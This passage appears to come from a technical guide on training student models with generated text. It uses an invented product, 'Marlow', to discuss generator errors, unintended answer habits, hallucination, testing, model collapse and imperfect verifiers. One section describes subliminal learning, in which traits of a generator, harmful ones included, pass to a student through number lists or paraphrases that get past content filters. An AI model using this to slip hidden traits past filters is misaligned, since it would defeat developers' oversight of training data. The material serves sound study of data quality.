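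Student models very likely still learn some of the facts their generators invent, because a student cannot distinguish an invented fact from a real one that is new to it. These papers do not establish how often this happens at a given error rate.

### True answers that teach bad habits

The student can learn something the developer did not want even if every variant is accurate. Yandex found two such problems after adding question-and-answer pairs from its search system to pretraining.

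The first came from ambiguous questions. One training question about crows could be read in Russian as asking how many eggs they lay, how long they sit on them or when they breed. The answer gave the number of eggs, which was true, without mentioning the other readings. When the trained model got a similar question that asked about time, it replied that a crow lays 4–6 eggs. With one unrelated example question in the prompt, it gave the breeding season. It gave the incubation period of 18–19 days only when the prompt had two.

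The second problem was a repeated answer format. When a training question asked how old someone was, the answer also gave the date of birth and, for dead people, the date of death. The model learned these dates as part of an answer about age. The table shows how an example in the prompt could then change the model's answers about dead writers.

| Example in the prompt | Answer for Lermontov | Answer for Turgenev |
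|---|---|---|
| Pushkin's year of birth | 1814 | 1818 |
| Pushkin's years of birth and death | 1814–1841 | 1818–1883 |
| Examples without dates | 26 years | 64 years |

Every question was about a person's age. The model kept giving ages for living people, perhaps because the training answers about them contained only one date that it could confuse with the age.

All of these training answers would pass a check against the source. Yandex rewrote the question-and-answer data in different styles and contexts and trained again, and neither effect then appeared in the examples it tested. It reports only a handful of examples and no failure rates, so the rewriting may have reduced the problems without eliminating them.

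Marlow's questions could easily create the same habits. If every answer about the release date ends with advice to contact the support desk, the student may add that advice to unrelated answers. If the answer to "Who deals with problems with Marlow?" is always the support desk, the student may send billing disputes there too. More variety should weaken the first habit. To weaken the second, the developer should also rewrite the question so that it is specifically about faults, because 20 rewordings of an ambiguous question could all keep the same unintended reading.

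The student can also learn similar habits from errors spread across seeds. If the generator drops "usually" whenever it writes a question, each seed might have only one faulty variant, which its other variants would outweigh. The student could still learn to give unqualified answers to questions. Krestnikov found a possible parallel in mathematics. When a visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the correct answer's share fell below 50%, although the models' lower confidence in the arithmetic could also explain this.

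### Traits that pass through clean data

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they named *subliminal learning*. They prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Other traits, including harmful ones, passed to copies in the same way.

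The effect largely disappeared when the student and generator had different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. If a student starts from the same weights as its generator did, a small enough training step towards the generator's outputs cannot move it away from the generator overall, whatever the outputs are about. This result does not apply to a student that starts from different weights.

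Simon Schrodi and colleagues, also in 2025, found that the effect is fragile and that changes as small as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppress it. But it also occurs with data other than lists of numbers. As described in "Filtering the variants automatically", student models picked up a preference for dolphins or eagles from paraphrases that had passed a strict content filter.

For Marlow, the generator's ordinary habits are a more realistic concern than a love of owls. The developer can reduce the risk by choosing a generator from a different model family than the student, and by not giving the generator a persona that the student should not acquire. A stricter fact check will not help, because the trait does not depend on factual errors.

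### New facts and hallucination

Training on new facts can make a student model more likely to hallucinate, or confidently state things that are untrue, even if every variant is accurate. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning, and that intensive training on unfamiliar facts could increase hallucination. Yandex cites this as one reason to teach facts during pretraining rather than later.

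Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues explain how this could happen. Suppose the name John Estes never appeared in a model's training data, and fine-tuning teaches the model to answer "When was John Estes born?" with "1987". Besides the date, the model may learn to give a plausible year whenever someone asks when an unfamiliar person was born.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to write biographies and then checking its claims about 183 real people. 32.7% of its claims were correct when it was trained on biographies of real people, but only 15.4% were when it was trained on biographies of invented people. Accuracy also fell on medical subjects, from 69.9% to 64.4%, but hardly changed on short questions. The drop for biographies may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the training settings for the invented data to suit their own method.

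That method separates learning the facts from learning to use them:

1. Train a small set of additional weights on the facts, using several paraphrases of each.
2. Freeze those weights, and train a second set on the task, such as writing biographies. The model already has the facts it needs, so the task no longer rewards guessing.
3. Remove the first set, and keep the second.

When a model was trained on invented people with this method, 45.3% of its claims about real people were correct, a better result than ordinary training on real biographies gave. The developer would have to leave out step 3, which would delete everything the student had learned about Marlow. The experiment with Mira Telka's two professions suggests that keeping both sets of weights works, since the model answered from whichever set of facts was in place.

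A simpler approach is to fine-tune only on facts the model already knows, as in earlier work by Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues. In the same tests, this raised accuracy on questions about people to 41.2% but lowered it on medical subjects and short questions. The approach doesn't help teach facts about Marlow, but it could suit a separate round of training on how to answer questions.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that small models trained on invented biographies began to give overconfident answers about people who weren't in the training data, but were less confident in these answers than in those about people who were. A developer may therefore be able to catch some made-up answers by checking the probability the trained model assigns to them.

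Marlow's student is at risk of making up facts because all 200 facts in its training data are new to it and each appears about 17 times. It might make up a release date when asked about an assistant that does not exist. Including questions that call for "I don't know", as SYNTH does, is an easy precaution.

### Testing the student

Testing the student can reveal damage that the filter and the audit missed. Like the audit, the test should cover every seed. The developer should also check each seed's results separately, because a student that always gets two seeds wrong can still score 99% overall.

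Each seed needs several test questions in wordings that the training data does not contain. Zhu and colleagues wrote five questions for each kind of fact in their biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li had tested with one, in the same wording they used for fine-tuning. For Marlow, five questions per seed would make 1,000, and a program can mark the answers against a key written from the seeds. If the student gives the same wrong answer to all five questions, the developer should read that seed's variants for a systematic error. If it fails on only one wording, the cause may be a single faulty variant or an unfamiliar form of question.

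A scattered error will usually stay hidden when the student is tested at temperature 0. If the student has learned to output "May" one time in 17, asking 20 times at temperature 1 will reveal the error about 70% of the time. The developer should test at the temperature that users will get.

Other questions can target the errors that turned up in the audit:

| Possible damage | Question | Answer from a sound student |
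|---|---|---|
| Changed date | Could I have used Marlow in April 2026? | Yes, it came out on 3 March. |
| Invented reply time | How soon will the support desk reply? | It doesn't know. |
| Lost negation | Does Marlow store voice recordings? | No. |
| Lost qualifier | Does Marlow always reply within ten seconds? | Usually, but not always. |
| Ambiguity | Who handles billing disputes? | It doesn't know, unless a seed covers this. |
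| Repeated format | When did Marlow come out? | The date, without advice about faults. |
| Hallucination | When did the assistant Farlow come out? (It does not exist.) | It doesn't know of one. |

The untrained model should answer the same questions. If it also invents a release date for Farlow, the variants did not cause the problem.

To check whether the variants caused a wrong answer about Marlow, the developer can train a second student on the seeds alone, repeated to match the amount of text the first student was trained on. If the second student gives the right date and the first gives 3 May, the variants almost certainly caused the error. If both give 3 May, the error is probably in the seed. The comparison is less useful if the second student can't answer at all, which may happen often because repetition is a poor way to teach facts.

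A third student could train on copies of the seeds that differ only in formatting. Zhu and colleagues used a program to put quotation marks or asterisks around each text, indent it, or add extra spaces, none of which can change a fact. In their biography test, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 7.1% to 24.3%. Adding two reworded versions of each text instead gave 24.9%, and using both methods gave 54.9%. A program made the rewordings by filling templates with the correct details, so they had none of the scattered errors a generator would make. If Marlow's formatting-only student does as well as the one trained on variants, the developer can avoid the generator's errors.

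The developer can also measure how many errors this particular student tolerates. One way is to invent 50 facts about an imaginary product, write 20 correct variants of each, and plant wrong dates in five groups of ten facts:

- one wrong date among the 20 variants
- five variants with the same wrong date
- five variants with different wrong dates
- ten variants with the same wrong date
- ten variants with different wrong dates

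The developer then trains a spare copy of the student on these variants, tests it, and discards it. If the copy answers correctly in the first group but repeats the wrong date in the fourth, scattered errors at Marlow's rate are probably harmless to the student, and any remaining checking time should go to seeds whose variants share a mistake.

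## Using the trained model to generate the next round

A developer who wants more variants after the first round can reuse that round's results in two ways. One is to add accepted variants to the prompts, as in *Self-Instruct*, so that later variants are modeled on earlier ones. The other is to replace the original generator with the student, so that whatever the student learned from the first batch, including the errors, affects the next one.

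### Variants made from variants

The table follows one error through three rounds of the invented Marlow example.

| Round | Text in the prompt | New variant | Agrees with the prompt text? | Agrees with the seed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marlow came out on 3 March 2026. (the seed) | Marlow came out on 3 May 2026. | No, but the filter misses it | No |
| 2 | Marlow came out on 3 May 2026. | Marlow's release date was 3 May 2026. | Yes | No |
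| 3 | Marlow's release date was 3 May 2026. | When did Marlow come out? On 3 May 2026. | Yes | No |

The generator made only one mistake, in round 1. If the developer makes 20 variants from each accepted variant, that mistake becomes 20 wrong dates in round 2 and 400 in round 3. A filter that compares each variant with the text it was generated from will accept them all. If the program stores the original seed's number with every variant, the filter can compare them with the seed's date, "3 March 2026", instead. If the developer generates every variant from the original seed, later rounds can't copy the mistake.

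The share of faulty texts grows with the number of successive rewrites, following the same formula as for the number of facts in a text (see "The errors generators make and how often"). If later rewrites never restore a lost fact, Marlow's residual error rate of 1.16% rises to 3.4% after three rewrites and 11% after ten. The rate stays at 1.16% if every round starts from the seeds.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model translate news articles into another language and back up to 100 times. One article, translated through Thai, was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car. By the tenth round trip, a bus had been fined, and by the fiftieth, a bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. Repeated rephrasing in English also lost facts steadily, even with a prompt to preserve the full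 meaning. In the translation tests, a stricter prompt slowed the loss. At a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

Repeated paraphrasing can also remove more and more qualifiers. When Belem and colleagues had a Claude model paraphrase radiology sentences five times in a row, 20% sounded more certain after the first paraphrase and 40% after the fifth. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

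### Model collapse

When the student model generates the next round, it can still copy the right date if the seed example is in its prompt. If the prompt only asks for a question about Marlow, the student has to use the date it learned in training. If it learned the wrong date, "3 May", it will repeat that error in the new data.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied models trained on the output of earlier models. They call the gradual loss of the original data's features over successive generations *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first, and later the output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

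Rare content disappears because each generation is trained on only a finite sample. Suppose one safety warning appears in just one of 4,000 Marlow texts, and a student that has learned all the frequencies perfectly writes 4,000 new texts without any seeds in the prompt. The chance that none of them contains the warning is (1 − 1/4,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a model trained only on those texts then can't learn the warning from them. For a fact that appears in 20 of the original texts, the chance of it being lost this way is about two in a billion.

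Estimation errors accumulate as well. Suppose each generation estimates the average of some quantity from M samples of the previous model's output, then generates from that estimate. Each new error adds to the old ones, so after k generations the typical error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{k/M}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the original data. With 100 samples per generation, this is a tenth of a standard deviation after one generation and a full standard deviation after 100. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in a similar setting the spread of the data also shrinks to zero. Neural networks add further errors, because they can't represent every pattern exactly and training is imperfect. The process can be slow, though. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that forgetting takes a long time in simple cases with many samples.

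Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue passages from that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well. One early continuation mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly, but those models also trained for twice as many passes over their data.

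### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that most earlier studies had replaced the old data in each round. They trained a series of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on children's stories. Error on real stories rose when they replaced the previous data with each model's output, but it stayed level or fell when they added the output to the original stories and all earlier output. Models trained on purely generated text that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain the whole difference.

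They also analysed linear regression, where the effect has a simple form. Errors in the table are multiples of the first-round error.

| Training data in round i | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New generated data, always the same amount | 1 | 100 |
| New generated data, in growing amounts | 1/i | 5.2 |
| The original data and everything generated since | 1/i² | 1.63 |

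In the last case, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data, so its errors move the result 1/i as far and add 1/i² as much squared error. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The total error can be limited without the model correcting its mistakes. If the Marlow developer keeps the 200 seeds and adds 4,000 variants in each of three rounds, the seeds make up 1.6% of the texts. If all the variants of one seed were wrong, the data would contain 60 false texts alongside that one correct seed.

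*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a less encouraging theoretical result, a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with the result above, because error can stay within a limit even when more data no longer reduces it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) notes that small fixed shares of human data seem insufficient, and treats the amount needed as an open question.

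The experiment closest to Marlow's situation tested facts directly. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained ten generations of OPT-125m on mixtures of true statements and the previous model's output. Some series restarted from the original pretrained model in each generation, and others continued training the previous model. The table gives accuracy averaged over generations 6 to 10.

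| True statements in the mixture | Restarted | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

Models trained only on true statements scored 55%. The continued models could beat this because they kept facts from earlier generations, but they also kept facts that were no longer true. In a version where 40% of the people moved between generations and 30% of the statements were true, the continued models gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the restarted models. So if Marlow's support desk closes, the developer should remove the old variants and restart from the base model.

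Marlow's facts would probably survive better than Le's. Half of the invented people appeared only about once in each training set, and the models generated text without any seed in the prompt.

### Training with an imperfect verifier

A verifier can also bring outside information into the loop, but it brings its own mistakes too. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the consequences for linear regression. With one input, the task is to find the slope of a line from scattered points:

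1. Fit a slope to a small set of real points.
2. Generate new points from the fitted line, with random noise.
3. Have the verifier accept the points that lie close enough to its own line.
4. Fit a new slope to the accepted points alone, then repeat from step 2.

In the general version, a point has inputs x and output y, and the verifier accepts it if

$$|y - x^{\top}\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

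Here θ_c is the verifier's own coefficients (Yi and colleagues call this its "knowledge center"), r sets how strict the verifier is, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's *bias* is the distance between θ_c and the true coefficients.

Suppose the true slope is 2.0, the verifier's slope is 2.1, and each round halves the distance between the model's slope and the verifier's. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out sampling noise.

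| Round | Poor first estimate | Error | Good first estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.70 | 0.30 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 2.09 | 0.09 |
| Long run | 2.10 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.10 |

The poor estimate improves for two rounds, passes the truth and gets worse again. The good estimate gets worse from the start.

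More generally, the first estimate varies with the real points that happened to be available. Let v be its variance, Δ the verifier's bias, and ρ the share of the distance to the verifier's slope that remains after a round. In this simplified version, the expected squared error after one round is

$$\rho^2 v + (1-\rho)^2\Delta^2 + \frac{s}{n}$$

where the last term is the noise from having only n accepted points. Filtering reduces the variance and adds bias. The round helps if the total is less than v, which requires a noisy first estimate, a verifier with little bias, and plenty of accepted points. In the example, with so many points that the last term vanishes, the first estimate's typical error has to be more than about 0.06.

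Over many rounds, the theorem by Yi and colleagues gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_k - \theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_0 - \theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

The hats mark estimates, and k is the number of rounds. Since ρ is less than 1, the influence of the first estimate, and with it that of the real data, fades over the rounds. The sampling noise also vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The model's coefficients therefore converge to the verifier's, and the verifier's strictness affects only how fast. With an unbiased verifier, the model reaches the true coefficients. A slightly biased verifier can help at first, but the gains then stall or reverse, and a strongly biased one leaves the model worse than it began.

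A similar drift could affect wording. Suppose 90% of Marlow's texts about reply times contain "usually", and the verifier accepts every text without the word but only 80% of those with it. If each student reproduces the frequencies in its training data and writes the next batch from memory, the share with "usually" falls to 82% after three rounds and 49% after ten. The change in any one round is small, but the changes accumulate because nothing in the loop corrects them.

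Yi and colleagues also tested an image generator that started with only 500 handwritten digits. With a strong verifier, its images improved quickly and then levelled off. Weaker verifiers made the images stop improving early or get worse.

The language-model test used SmolLM2-135M, which wrote news summaries for 15 rounds. The verifier kept the 12.5% that overlapped most with human-written summaries. Scores rose and then levelled off with this filtering, but stayed near their starting point without it. Because the verifier had the human-written summaries and used the same measure as the final test, the experiment couldn't show a language model drifting towards a verifier's mistakes.

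### How strict the verifier should be

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also analysed linear regression, but with a verifier that compares each answer with the true one and accepts it if the two are within distance δ. The generator adds random noise of size τ to its answers, which plays a similar role to temperature in a language model.

The noise can help because it sometimes cancels the model's error. If the noise τ is larger than the model's typical error and the threshold δ is much smaller than the noise, the accepted answers are mostly ones where the two cancelled. When training updates all the weights, the part of the error inherited from the old model then shrinks in proportion to (δ/τ)⁴. Halving the threshold divides this inherited error by 16, but also roughly halves the number of accepted answers.

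With too little noise, wrong answers stay wrong, and the verifier mainly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well. Too much noise also increases error, so a moderate amount works best. Tightening the verifier's threshold can also do harm when training updates only some of the weights, because too few answers pass to offset the errors in the frozen weights. Over repeated rounds, the original error shrinks quickly only if the threshold is small compared with the noise.

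Suppose a student always answers "3 May" when asked for Marlow's release date at temperature 0. A perfect verifier rejects every answer, so the next training set contains nothing about the date. If the student gives the correct date, 3 March, 5% of the time at a higher temperature, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing it at least once. This reason for raising the temperature applies only when the student answers from memory. If the seed is in the prompt, the student can copy the date from it, and extra randomness mostly adds errors.

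### What experiments on language models support

| Conclusion | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting accumulates changes | Direct tests, including 100 rewrites by models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Training on generated text alone loses rare content | Direct tests on models with up to 125 million parameters |
| Keeping the original data limits the damage | Direct tests on models with up to 125 million parameters |
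| Filtering can improve a model over several rounds | One test on a 135-million-parameter model, with human-written answers |
| Repeated training ends at the verifier's mistakes | By analogy with regression |
| A moderate threshold and amount of noise work best | By analogy with regression |

Sheen and Zhou also tested their predictions on real language data, using a linear model to predict people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. Intermediate thresholds and noise levels again worked best, but the model did not generate text. The training experiments in the table used models far smaller than those developers use today, so their rates of decline are a poor guide to how fast a modern student model would decline.

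### Running another round for Marlow

The Marlow developer may not need the student as a generator. The original generator can make another 4,000 variants from the same 200 seeds for a few dollars, and it has not learned the first batch's mistakes. Using the student makes more sense if it is much cheaper to run or writes better in the required style.

In either case, every prompt should contain a seed, and every training set should include all 200 seeds. Adding the earlier variants is reasonable if they passed their audit, but the developer should then repeat the seeds more often so that the seeds' share of the training set doesn't keep shrinking.

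The verifier needs information that the student lacks. If the student writes from memory, the verifier should have the seed or the release records. If the seed is in the prompt, a text search or a different model can still catch errors the student would miss. The student's own confidence is a bad filter. When Le trained models only on generated text and kept the half that each model rated most likely, 5% of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57% when keeping a random half.

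Each round also needs a new audit against the original seeds, because a good early result can be misleading. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make successive reversible edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging them again. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% for preserving the documents after two edits, but after twenty, GPT 5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%. No training took place between the edits, so the rates don't apply to Marlow, but a clean audit of round 1 is similarly weak evidence about round 3.

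The auditors should compare facts rather than rely on how well the text reads, since *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that fluency and factual accuracy can diverge in repeatedly trained models. The developer should also give every student the same seed-based test. If the fault rate rises or the test score falls, the developer can discard the round and return to the previous student.
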